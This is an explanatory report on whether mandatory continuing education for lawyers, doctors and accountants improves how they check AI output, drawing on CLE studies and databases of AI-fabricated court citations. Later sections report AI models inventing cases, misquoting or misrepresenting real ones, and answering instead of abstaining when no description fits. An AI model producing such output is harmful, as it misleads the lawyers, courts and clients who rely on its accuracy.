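# Do Mandatory Continuing Education Requirements Change How Professionals Supervise AI Outputs?

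## What education mandates require and what supervising AI output involves

A continuing education mandate requires professionals to complete set coursework after qualifying in order to keep their licence. Most US lawyers and nearly all US doctors and certified public accountants (CPAs) work under one. The coursework is called continuing legal education (CLE) for lawyers, continuing medical education (CME) for doctors and continuing professional education (CPE) for accountants. Regulators have long used these mandates to promote particular subjects, such as ethics or opioid prescribing, and a few have begun to add artificial intelligence. Whether the added hours make anyone better at catching an AI system's mistakes is an open question, and it matters in practice because the person who signs the brief or the diagnosis is responsible for the software's errors.

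Legal professionals' use of generative AI has outpaced their training in it. EDRM's *From Training to Execution* (2026), an article from an electronic-discovery trade group, cites an industry survey in which 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose generative AI for work, while 54% of law firms offered no AI training and 43% had no AI policy. Courts have responded by requiring education. The New Jersey Supreme Court announced a compulsory technology credit for lawyers in *Attorney Responsibilities as to Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies* (New Jersey Courts, 2025), after considering proposals on the risks of AI. Judges also order coursework as a remedy. Esquire Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay $4,000 and take a course on AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist.

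Medicine and accountancy have moved more slowly. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (August 2026) lists what each US medical board requires, and AI is not among the compulsory topics. Most accountancy boards do not require an AI course either, according to MYCPE ONE, which sells such courses and so has little reason to understate the requirements.

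### How the mandates work

For lawyers, a state's highest court usually writes the continuing education rule and a board administers it. New Jersey requires 24 hours over two years, according to New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2026). Five of those hours must cover ethics or professionalism, and one must cover technology, starting with the cycle that ends in December 2027. Lawyers certify their own completion and keep their records. In most US states, a lawyer who doesn't comply risks administrative suspension until the hours are completed. Ontario leaves continuing education to the profession's own regulator, the Law Society, which requires 12 hours a year and a report of the activities that filled them, according to *Ensuring Professional Competence?*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw.

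State medical boards set continuing education requirements for doctors, often under a statute. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) reports that 63 of 67 boards require at least 15 hours a year, and 40 or 50 hours over two years is common. Indiana, Montana, New York and South Dakota set no total. Boards have traditionally relied on doctors to report their own compliance, and audited a sample. Colorado began requiring 30 hours over two years in January 2026 and lets its board audit up to 5% of renewals annually. A doctor there who fails to comply without reasonable cause can face a charge of unprofessional conduct.

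Some states are now checking everyone instead of auditing a sample. Texas used to require electronic logging only from doctors the board had picked for audit, according to the Texas Medical Association's *CME E-Tracking Mandate Begins Sept. 1*. Since September 2026, every doctor renewing a license has had to log their hours, and the board will block the renewal if it cannot verify them, according to Mega Doctor News' *Texas Requires Continuing Education Tracking System for Medical License Renewal*. The Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure made a similar change in February 2026 but kept its 40-hour requirement. Both reforms make it harder to lie about attendance, but neither requires boards to check what doctors learned.

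In accountancy, state boards require CPAs to take continuing education and enforce that requirement, while the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) write the national standards for courses, as NASBA's *The Standards* explains. The boards also set the number of hours. New York, for example, requires 40 hours within the past year from a licence applicant whose examination scores are more than ten years old.

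Revised course standards took effect in August 2026, though existing courses have until November 2028 to comply. The standards keep "completion verification" as one of their seven principles, according to *NASBA/AICPA Approve Revisions to the Statement on Standards for CPE* (Scruggs, 2026). The full text, which the New York State Education Department (2026) circulated in a public packet, grants one credit for fifty minutes of participation. To verify completion, a group course must record who attended and for how long. If software does the monitoring, it must prompt participants at unpredictable moments at least three times per credit. A self-study course must end in a test with at least five questions per credit and a pass mark of 70%, and the sponsor decides how many times a participant may retake it.

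For self-study the standards even supply a formula for turning material into credits:

credits = (words ÷ 180 + minutes of audio and video + 1.85 × number of questions) ÷ 50

The formula uses an assumed reading speed of 180 words per minute and an assumed 1.85 minutes per question, so a text of about 6,300 words with eight questions is worth one credit. It estimates time spent without accounting for how hard the material is or how much of it people retain.

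All of these requirements are based on hours. Licence-holders meet them by spending time on courses and do not have to prove any skill. Some rules give limited recognition to the alternative, demonstrated competence, which means skill that a person shows on a test or in practice. Missouri requires doctors to complete 50 hours, or 40 if they can prove they took a test afterwards. California credits a doctor who passes a specialty board examination with 100 hours, which covers four years. Both options are voluntary, and the default is still to count hours.

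The Slaw column criticizes legal regulators for concentrating on entry to the profession, doing little to check the quality of work afterwards, and basing their choices on little or no empirical evidence. Ontario does review some young practices (473 in 2019, of which about a third needed a second review), but the reviews cover file management, finances and client communication and do not assess legal skill. The column agrees with Alice Woolley, a Canadian judge, who argued that compulsory courses only give lawyers an opportunity to improve.

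### Supervision as a task

A human overseer is responsible for checking an AI system's output and has the power to reject, correct or stop it. The work has four parts. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted brief that cites thirty cases must first decide whether to check the citations, and which ones. Second, she must find any errors, such as an invented case or a real one that does not support the sentence it is cited for. Third, she must override the draft, even if it reads well and is due that night. Fourth, she must correct it by finding an authority that does support the sentence. A course may improve her ability to find errors without changing whether she checks, and that ability does not help with citations she never looks up.

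The review of earlier research in *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) concludes that human checking of algorithms often becomes procedural rather than substantive. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software auditing that draws on research in humans, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a nodule that the software left unmarked. Training people to doubt what the software asserts does not help them catch problems it fails to flag.

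Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A doctor who distrusts the software but signs off its mistaken suggestion at the end of a long shift has over-relied on it. This distinction matters when judging courses, because scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI can improve without any change in behaviour. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, which wastes time and sometimes replaces a good answer with a worse one.

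Experimenters can measure both under-reliance and over-reliance on AI if they know in advance which outputs are wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged AI drafts after the researchers had added errors to some of them. Rejecting a clean draft counted as under-reliance, and missing the errors in a faulty one counted as over-reliance.

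### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how a reviewer performs. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
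| Output is right | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The reviewer rejected 8 of the 10 wrong outputs, a hit rate of 80%, and 9 of the 90 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Accepting the other two wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting the nine correct ones is under-reliance. Although the reviewer is fairly good, more than half of the 17 rejections were mistakes.

Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100% but is useless. Overall accuracy can also mislead, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows. Participants received AI advice that was right three times out of four, through interfaces of increasing richness. With the plainest interface, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With the richest, which added explanations and a breakdown of the advice, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. Total correct decisions rose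 from 61.8% to 66.9% even though more errors got past, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Participants had become more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

A course could also make people too suspicious. An hour of stories about AI failures might raise the hit rate, but the false-alarm rate would rise with it. Psychologists use a separate measure, d′ or discrimination, for how well a person tells wrong output from right, regardless of how readily they reject output in general. Any claim that training improved supervision needs evidence on both rates.

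### From attendance to outcome

An education mandate protects clients or patients only if professionals attend the training, learn something usable about how AI output fails, check work differently afterwards, and let fewer errors through as a result.

Regulators enforce only attendance, and the required courses may not cover AI. New Jersey's definition of technology also covers cybersecurity, electronic evidence and vendor oversight, so a lawyer can meet the new requirement without hearing about AI.

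Professionals can complete a course without learning the material. An accountant can pass a self-study course after missing three in ten questions, and can retake the test as many times as the sponsor allows. The questions also differ greatly from the work itself. Someone who can pick the right definition of a fabricated citation from four options may still miss one in a long document. AI material also becomes outdated quickly. Under the continuing education standards for accountants, sponsors must review fast-changing courses at least once a year, which is slow for a technology whose typical errors change with each new model.

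The weakest step seems to be the one from knowing more about AI to checking its output differently. Ibrahim and colleagues list limited education about where AI systems fail as one reason skilled professionals accept wrong output, which supports teaching them. But they also list lack of time, which a course does not address. Some evidence also links knowing more about AI with relying on it more. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people gave a view on a position that experts held, discussed it with a conversational AI, and then decided again. Those with higher AI literacy were more likely to move away from the experts after the conversation, which the study counted as reliance on the AI. This modest correlation (a standardised coefficient of 0.176) cannot show that teaching AI literacy causes reliance, but it is a reason not to assume that literacy makes people more cautious.

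Changing how the work is done may help more here than training the people who do it. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise they can make over-reliance worse. An employer can build such steps into the software without requiring anyone to take a course.

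Finally, better checking may not improve outcomes. A reviewer may reject a wrong answer but replace it with another wrong one, or catch an error that a pharmacist or opposing counsel might have caught anyway. Investigating false alarms also takes time away from other work.

Even modest losses between attending a course and applying it add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of attendees learn the lesson, half of those change how they check, and the change raises the share of wrong outputs they catch from 60% to 80%. The average across all attendees then rises by 8 percentage points. If 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong, that is less than one extra catch per 100 outputs. An effect this small can be hard to detect in complaints or malpractice claims, even when the course is good.

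### Whether a course works and whether compulsion works

The claim that a course improves the people who take it is different from the claim that requiring courses improves a profession. Researchers can test the first by randomly assigning volunteers to a course or to none and comparing their work. To test the second, they need to compare places, usually with difference-in-differences, which measures the change in a state that adopted a rule against the change over the same period in states that did not.

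The answers can differ because a mandate changes who attends. Professionals who would have come anyway gain nothing from being compelled. The rest may take the cheapest hour available and read email through it, and when many people want credits more than skill, sponsors have reason to sell easy courses. But volunteers for a course on AI errors probably already worry about them, and a mandate also reaches people who don't. The argument for compulsion depends heavily on those people, and a trial with volunteers provides little evidence about them.

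Neither claim has been tested directly for AI supervision under a licensing rule. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare how well professionals catch wrong AI output with and without an AI course mandate. There has been little to study, since New Jersey's lawyers will first report on their technology credit in early 2028. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from older mandates on other subjects, trials of courses, experiments in which trained professionals received faulty AI advice, and occupations that insert known errors into a reviewer's work to see who notices. Each source measures some of the steps between a mandate and better supervision, but in a setting that differs from that of a lawyer or doctor reviewing AI output under a licensing rule.

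## Compulsory continuing education for US lawyers

American lawyers have had compulsory continuing education for fifty years, and states introduced it at different times, so researchers can compare them. Most of these mandates predate generative AI, but they are measured in hours, as the new technology credits are.

### Adoption and aims

Continuing legal education (CLE) began as a voluntary service. Ziegler and Kuhn, in *Is MCLE a Good Thing?* (the M stands for mandatory), trace it to courses for lawyers returning from the Second World War, which the American Bar Association (ABA) helped turn into a national programme from 1947. Minnesota and Iowa became the first states to require CLE in 1975, after the Watergate scandal had damaged lawyers' reputation and Chief Justice Warren Burger had warned that the quality of legal representation was declining. Half the states had a mandate by 1986,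 and Connecticut adopted one in 2017. According to Schein (2020), in *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education*, the only jurisdictions without one by then were Massachusetts, Maryland, Michigan, South Dakota and the District of Columbia.

Supporters of the Minnesota scheme wanted to teach practical skills that law schools neglected, strengthen lawyers' sense of professional responsibility and reduce malpractice claims. In 1986 an ABA commission called for mandates across the country and suggested that examinations might be appropriate, but states adopted hour requirements without examinations. Schein points out that the commission proposed no way to tell whether legal services improved.

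US jurisdictions adopted these mandates without much evidence that they worked. Ogden's *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education* (1984), a study of Colorado's mandate, reported that hardly anyone had measured the effects, partly because reliable evaluation techniques were lacking. A District of Columbia task force later spent two years on the question and found no data showing that compulsory courses improve competence, but still supported a mandate.

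Mandates brought in lawyers who had been staying away from courses. Ziegler and Kuhn cite surveys in Ohio and Colorado showing that fewer than half of lawyers regularly attended courses before the mandate. Some Colorado lawyers who would not have gone voluntarily said the courses were useful. Their satisfaction has some value, but it isn't evidence that their work improved.

Michigan is the only state Ziegler and Kuhn know of that has abandoned a mandate, which it did in 1994, after seven years. In a small experiment the state's bar ran in 1989–90, newly admitted lawyers who took the courses knew more law than a control group, both soon afterwards and later on. But the task force reviewing the mandate declined to rely on the experiment because of flaws in its method. Even without those flaws, the experiment would only have shown that new lawyers can learn law from a course.

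### Comparing complaint rates

The simplest way to look for an effect on clients is to compare complaints in states with and without a mandate. Schein did this using the number of complaints to disciplinary bodies as a percentage of licensed lawyers:

| | 2002 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States listed as having a mandate | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Places without a mandate | 5.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

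Schein concluded that mandates had no impact on discipline, but his figures can't support a conclusion either way. Places without a mandate may have had fewer complaints all along, for reasons such as the kind of clients their lawyers serve, and Schein did not adjust for these differences. Complaints also fell by about a third both in places with a mandate and in places without one.

Some of the entries are also wrong. Schein's list of mandate states includes Connecticut and New Jersey in every year, although he reports that they adopted their rules in 2017 and 2010. It also includes Alaska, Hawaii, Illinois and Nebraska, which had no mandate in 2002 according to the adoption dates in Ziegler and Kuhn. New Jersey's complaint rate drops from 13.0% to 2.0% between 2002 and 2010, probably because the two figures count different things. The state does not publish complaints that never become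 investigations, and its rate of investigations alone was about 2%.

Schein also points to Texas, where the number of sanctions stayed constant between 2002 and 2009. The number of active lawyers grew from about 75,000 to 86,000 over that period, so the number of sanctions per lawyer fell.

Ziegler and Kuhn reached the opposite conclusion after studying five states that adopted mandates between 2001 and 2010. They compared average disciplinary figures for the three years before each mandate with those for the three years beginning with its introduction. Investigations per lawyer fell in all five states. Complaints fell in two of the four states with data, and public sanctions fell in three of five but more than doubled in Alaska. Only the fall in investigations was statistically significant, and it would not have been under the usual two-tailed test. Ziegler and Kuhn used a one-tailed test,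 which assumes in advance that any effect will be in the expected direction.

A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison states, so it could not separate the effect of a mandate from other changes at the time. In Illinois, investigations fell from 7.1 to 6.5 per 100 lawyers in the three years before the mandate, then from 6.2 to 6.0 in the three years from its introduction. The decline was already under way and, if anything, slowed after the mandate. Much of Hawaii's improvement is due to one unusually bad year, 2007, in the "before" period.

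### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences deals with this problem by subtracting the change that happened elsewhere:

effect = (after − before, where the rule was adopted) − (after − before, where it was not)

Schein's data allow a rough comparison between Illinois, which introduced its mandate in 2006, and Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan and the District of Columbia, which had no mandate in either year.

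| Complaints per 100 lawyers | 2002 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 8.20 | 6.50 | −1.70 |
| Average of the four comparison places | 5.40 | 3.95 | −1.45 |
| Difference | | | −0.25 |

Most of the improvement in Illinois disappears in the comparison, because complaints were also falling elsewhere. They fell by 21% in Illinois and 27% in the comparison group, so Illinois did slightly worse in proportional terms. One state and two years of data are too little to prove anything about CLE, but they show why a comparison group is needed.

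The method assumes that, without the mandate, complaints in the adopting state would have changed by as much as they did elsewhere. This assumption would fail if, for example, a legislature or court imposed the mandate in response to a run of scandals, and complaints then fell because the run had ended. Researchers can check whether complaints followed similar trends in adopting and comparison states before the rule changed. They can also study many states that adopted mandates at different times, which reduces the influence of an event that coincided with one state's mandate. Late adopters can then serve as comparisons for early ones until their own mandates begin.

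Kyle Rozema, a law professor at Northwestern University, used this staggered adoption in a 2025 working paper to study the size and make-up of the profession, and misconduct. According to ABA Journal's *Do CLE requirements affect bar size?*, he analysed data from 1970 to 2019, a period that starts before the first mandates and covers nearly all of the adoptions.

Mandates reduced the number of licensed lawyers in a state by 5%. Rozema writes in the conclusion reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *How Do Continuing Education Requirements Affect A Workforce?* that most of the fall appears to come from people who did not practise full-time there. He told the ABA Journal that the requirements affect whether some retired lawyers keep an active licence and whether lawyers elsewhere get an extra one. They don't seem to drive out lawyers with a substantial practice in the state. He reports suggestive evidence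 that the burden falls more heavily on rural and solo lawyers, whose clients have fewer alternatives.

Rozema found no evidence that adopting a mandate reduced consumer complaints. When he looked at compliance deadlines, he found that lawyers were 5% less likely to face discipline in the year after they completed their CLE, an effect he describes as modest and short-term. Higher-risk lawyers were also more likely than others to leave the profession around those deadlines.

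The deadline effect is the paper's most encouraging sign that courses change behaviour, but it is small. Illinois issued 141 public sanctions in 2008, among about 74,000 lawyers. A 5% reduction there would be about seven sanctions a year. An effect that small could easily be missed in a state's complaint figures, so the absence of a detectable fall in complaints does not rule it out. An effect that fades within a year or so might come from a timely reminder of the rules as much as from any new skill. If the reminder is what helps, shorter and more frequent sessions might do more good than a block of hours every two years.

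Fagan (2019), in *Reducing Ethical Misconduct of Attorneys with Mandatory Ethics Training*, found a much larger benefit. Using data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 2007 to 2014, he estimated that one more required hour of ethics CLE a year reduces misconduct charges by 10.5%. Unlike Rozema, he examined only hours on a single subject and misconduct related to that subject, and targeted teaching may well work better than general coursework. But 10.5% is a large effect for one hour of teaching, and Fagan acknowledges that the estimate requires several strong assumptions. The data also cover only eight years, so the estimate depends heavily on why particular states changed their ethics hours in that period. The result justifies testing targeted courses properly, but not assuming that an hour on AI would cut AI-related errors by a similar amount.

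### Better averages without better lawyers

The departures in Rozema's study could affect the average quality of lawyers as well as their number. A mandate can raise that average by causing weaker lawyers to leave, even if nobody learns anything.

Suppose a state has 1,000 lawyers. Each year, 900 of them draw 8 complaints per 100 lawyers and the other 100 draw 16 per 100, for a total of 88 complaints, or 8.8 per 100 lawyers. A new continuing education requirement then leads 50 of the higher-risk lawyers to give up their licences. The remaining 950 draw 80 complaints, or 8.4 per 100. The complaint rate has fallen even though the lawyers still in practice are exactly as careful as before.

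Departures can also raise the rate. If the 50 who leave are retired lawyers without clients, the number of complaints stays at 88, and the rate rises to 9.3 per 100. Rozema found that most of the lost licences seem to have belonged to people with little practice in the state, but that higher-risk lawyers left at higher rates. Complaints per licensed lawyer could therefore rise or fall after a mandate for reasons unrelated to learning.

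Lawyers can often leave the CLE system easily by going inactive. In California, lawyers who do so don't have to complete CLE for the time they are inactive, according to the State Bar of California's *Inactive or Not Eligible Status*. In Above the Law's *Active or Inactive* (2024), a columnist who had practised for 48 years listed freedom from the requirement among the advantages of going inactive. Other lawyers lose active status involuntarily because they miss the CLE deadline. Ziegler and Kuhn note that a missed deadline can be an early sign of addiction, illness or an unmanageable workload, in which case the suspension may protect clients.

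That is a benefit, but a regulator could get it more cheaply by requiring lawyers to fill in a form every year. It also doesn't show whether regulators should require a particular course. If penalties for fabricated citations fell after a state introduced an AI credit, some of the fall might be because careless lawyers had given up their licences. To find out whether lawyers learned anything from the course, researchers would need to follow the same lawyers before and after they took it, and compare them with similar lawyers who had not.

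### Real estate agents

Real estate agents are a useful comparison because many work only occasionally, so even a small requirement can push people out. In 2011, Illinois increased the training hours required of both new applicants and existing agents. *Real Estate Licensing in Illinois*, a report on the change by the University of Illinois's Labor Education Program, found that employment in the sector fell by 17%, mainly because of a one-time exit by existing agents with poor conduct records. Yet the number of disciplinary cases did not fall significantly.

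This is surprising, since losing the worst agents should reduce the number of disciplinary cases. Perhaps the agents who left had been doing little business, or there were too few cases to distinguish a fall from the usual variation. Either way, the extra hours changed who was in the occupation without a detectable benefit to the public. The rule also covered training for new applicants, so the result is not purely about continuing education.

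Massachusetts offers a cleaner test of continuing education, though with weaker data. From 1999, its real estate agents had to complete 12 hours every two years to stay active, with no final examination. Powell and Vorotnikov (2010), in *Real Estate Continuing Education*, used annual data from 1990 to 2008 and adjusted for home sales, house prices and internet use. They estimated that the mandate cut the number of active agents by 39% to 58%, depending on how quickly they assumed it took effect, and raised the remaining agents' incomes by 11% to 17%. They found no improvement in complaints. The state's association of estate agents had lobbied for the rule for six years, arguing that it would improve service.

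In passages quoted in Banker & Tradesman's *Study*, Powell and Vorotnikov inferred that the agents who left had been no worse than those who stayed. In Illinois, by contrast, the badly behaved left first. Their study has the same weakness as Ziegler and Kuhn's, since it follows one state without a comparison. They also had only 16 years of complaint data. Complaints that led to punishment averaged 56 a year but reached 324 in 2008, so that one year could distort the results. The drop in active agents is much harder to dismiss, because it was very large and happened when the rule took effect.

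Lawyers have more to lose by giving up a licence, which is probably why Rozema's figure is only 5%. But in all three cases, the mandate most clearly affected how many people held an active licence, and evidence of better service was weak or missing.

### Can complaints measure competence?

In *Can Continuing Legal Education Pass the Test?*, Georgetown law professor Rima Sirota (2022) calls mandatory CLE "indefensible in its current state". Lawyers spend millions of hours and hundreds of millions of dollars on it each year, with new, solo and public-interest lawyers bearing a disproportionate share. She found no evidence after forty-five years that it maintains competence, and argues that the profession has had long enough to produce better evidence. On Schein's estimates, fifteen hours at $100 each, plus the same hours at a billing rate of $250, cost an individual lawyer $5,250 a year, or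 about 4% of the average income he uses for lawyers.

Sirota wants the profession to either study and change CLE or abolish it. She takes medicine as her model because researchers there have tested courses for decades and providers have moved towards simulations and practice on cases. She suggests starting with courses on communicating with clients and evaluating them at the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model: whether participants were satisfied, whether they learned and remembered the material, whether their practice changed, and whether clients did better. Satisfaction is easy to measure, but the other levels require lawyers to give up time and let researchers examine their work, which raises confidentiality problems. Sirota thinks that anonymized records and incentives such as extra credits could overcome most of these difficulties.

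In a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the Canadian legal scholar Amy Salyzyn defends a third possibility, that CLE does some good that researchers cannot measure precisely. She points out that complaints and malpractice claims rise and fall for many reasons and reflect only work that falls below a minimum standard. If a course turned a decent lawyer into a very good one, these measures would not show it. She also thinks regulators may give weight to aims that are hard to quantify, such as professionalism and public confidence.

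Salyzyn is right about complaints, and her point weakens Schein's case against CLE. It weakens the favourable evidence just as much, since Ziegler and Kuhn relied on disciplinary records and Fagan on misconduct charges. But it doesn't show that CLE works, and after fifty years the burden of proof should rest on those who require it. Her objection also applies less to supervising AI than to legal work in general. There may be no agreed way to score a negotiation or strategic advice, but a researcher can put ten false citations into a draft and count how many a lawyer finds. Regulators who require an AI course could measure that skill directly instead of relying on complaints.

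Some regulators outside the United States now rely less on required hours. Compulsory continuing education spread from the US to New South Wales in 1987, Hong Kong in 1991 and all solicitors in England and Wales in 1998. Salyzyn reports that by 2021 an international survey for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulation in England and Wales, had found that regulators were "increasingly moving away from a generic durational requirement". American practice has changed less. Maryland is one of the last states without a mandate, and when the Workgroup to Study MCLE in Maryland considered what one should look like, it settled on 12 hours a year in its *Final Report and Recommendations* (2023).

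## Technology and AI courses for lawyers and fabricated citations in court

Fabricated citations, which are references to cases or passages that do not exist, are a better test of legal education than complaints from clients. Anyone with access to a law library can check whether a case is real, and a judge who finds a fake one usually says so in a public ruling. Several states require lawyers to study technology, so a researcher could in principle find out whether lawyers in those states file fewer fabricated citations.

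### The technology credits

Florida was the first state to require technology courses for lawyers, with a rule that took effect in 2017 and set three hours in each three-year cycle. North Carolina followed in 2019 with one hour a year. In July 2023, New York added one credit every two years on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection. California adopted one hour every three years. New Jersey will require one credit every two years from January 2027. That credit doesn't raise the total that lawyers must complete, according to Peña's *2026 CLE Rule Changes* (2026), a course vendor's guide, so the hour on technology will replace an hour on another subject.

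All five states set their requirements in hours, and none requires a test or teaching on AI. New Jersey comes closest, as its proposed list of suitable topics included the relevance of AI to legal research, discovery and brief-writing, according to Esquire Solutions.

Florida's technology credit requirement predates the first famous case of a chatbot inventing precedents by six years. The state's Supreme Court still decided in 2026 that it needed a rule on AI errors in filings, as Rabb reports in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses the amended rule, which requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The court evidently did not think it could rely on the courses alone to prevent these errors, but this doesn't prove that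 the courses failed, because a lawyer could spend all three hours on cybersecurity.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known record of these cases. His database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a profile in the ABA Journal. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by then. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

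The database's entries are rulings and other documents in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Charlotin says on the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that he generally leaves out mere allegations and does not try to track every false citation. The database therefore omits fabrications that nobody notices, and probably also those that a lawyer withdraws before the judge comments on them.

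An entry also does not necessarily record a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file on 12 October and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and some of the rest were warnings or orders to explain what had happened.

Two delays affect the recent figures. A ruling can come weeks or months after the filing, so rulings from the summer often concern briefs from the spring or earlier. Charlotin then has to find the ruling. The database held 2,184 cases when Vaquill checked it and grew by 150 over the next six weeks. At most 117 of those could date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were late additions from earlier quarters.

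An earlier snapshot, from 17 May, suggests a larger backlog. The database then held 1,455 cases, but the November figures imply that courts had issued about 1,630 of the rulings by that date: 944 before 2026, 462 in the first quarter of 2026 and, assuming an even pace through the second quarter, about 225 in its first seven weeks. Roughly 175 cases, more than a tenth, were therefore missing from the database.

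The third quarter's count will probably rise as well. It would need 59 late additions to match the second quarter, and the May backlog was three times that size. The fourth quarter's 117 cases put it on pace for about 200, and slow reporting is a more likely cause of a sudden fall of nearly half than a change in behaviour. The fairest comparison is between the first two quarters, because Charlotin has had almost five months or more to find those rulings. The two quarters differ by 27 cases, or 6%, which could easily be chance. A real decline is plausible, but these figures don't establish one.

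### Lawyers and people without lawyers

A continuing education credit can only affect people with a licence, and most people in the database don't have one. Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Charlotin's quarterly figures combine the two groups worldwide, so the drop of 86 between the first and third quarters doesn't show whether lawyers' cases fell. The total would have dropped by the same amount if cases from self-represented litigants had fallen by 100 and lawyers' cases had risen by 14.

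The annual figures for lawyers are less encouraging than the quarterly totals. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The monthly average rose from 17 in 2025 to 38 in 2026. Vaquill did not break down the 2026 figure by quarter, so lawyers' cases may have peaked early in the year and fallen since.

In *Who Checks the Citations*, a Princeton paper from June, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) reported steady growth in filings with fabricated citations. They found more than 1,000 by combining their own research with public datasets, including Charlotin's. Their graph shows the cumulative number of filings, which can never fall, so it doesn't rule out a decline in new ones. The paper is good evidence that the problem grew through early 2026, but it can't show whether the pace slowed afterwards.

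### Better models and subtler errors

Charlotin attributes any decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also credits greater awareness of the problem, according to another ABA Journal article, Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026).

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A brief with 30 citations would contain about 0.4 fakes on average at the lower rate and about two at the higher. Newer models also tended to cite more cases per document,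 and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that each new model is more reliable than the last. Charlotin could still be right, because AI companies have released newer generations since GPT-5.1, and lawyers may have benefited from them in the summer of 2026. Quarterly figures for lawyers and non-lawyers would help researchers test his explanation, because better models should reduce fabricated citations from both groups, while courses for lawyers should reduce them only from lawyers.

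Even if models invent fewer cases, they may make other mistakes that are harder to catch. Liu and colleagues describe five types of error:

| Error | What is wrong | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | Searching for the citation |
| Mismatched name | The name and the citation belong to different cases | Searching for the citation and comparing the names |
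| Wrong page | The case is right, but the page does not support the point | Opening the cited page |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | Searching the text of the case |
| Misrepresentation | The case does not support the claim | Reading and understanding the case |

Misrepresentation is already common. Demir's *Commit or Abstain* (2026) found that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). A real case cited for the wrong point passes a search in KeyCite, a standard citation-checking tool, and may look right to someone skimming it, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your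 documents*.

Demir also tested how AI models behave when no suitable authority is available. Each model read a passage from a US court opinion and chose which of several descriptions matched the case cited there. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the correct description with a wrong one, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models still chose a description in 38% to 86% of those passages. Demir ran them on low reasoning settings and several were cheap models, so stronger systems might do better. But the result suggests that a model that no longer invents cases may still cite a real one for the wrong claim.

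It is less clear that subtler errors are replacing invented cases. Subtler errors were already present in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023. Charlotin's entry for it records seven misrepresented cases as well as ten fabricated ones. Judges may also have started reading citations more closely and finding errors they would once have missed. Researchers would need to track each kind of error over time to show that one is replacing the other, and Demir reports only a total.

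A course that teaches lawyers to look up every case name will help them catch invented cases but not misrepresented ones. General awareness that AI makes mistakes may not help either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his own firm's subcommittee on AI. Over 200 of the firm's staff had taken its training, and it had a policy on AI. When he learned that quotations in his filing were false, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He surely knew that AI makes mistakes, though one example can't show how well training works on average.

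### Publicity and voluntary courses

Publicity alone has not kept lawyers from submitting fabricated citations. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in the year of *Mata* to 207 two years later. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, recalled expecting news of *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, an assumption he called naive.

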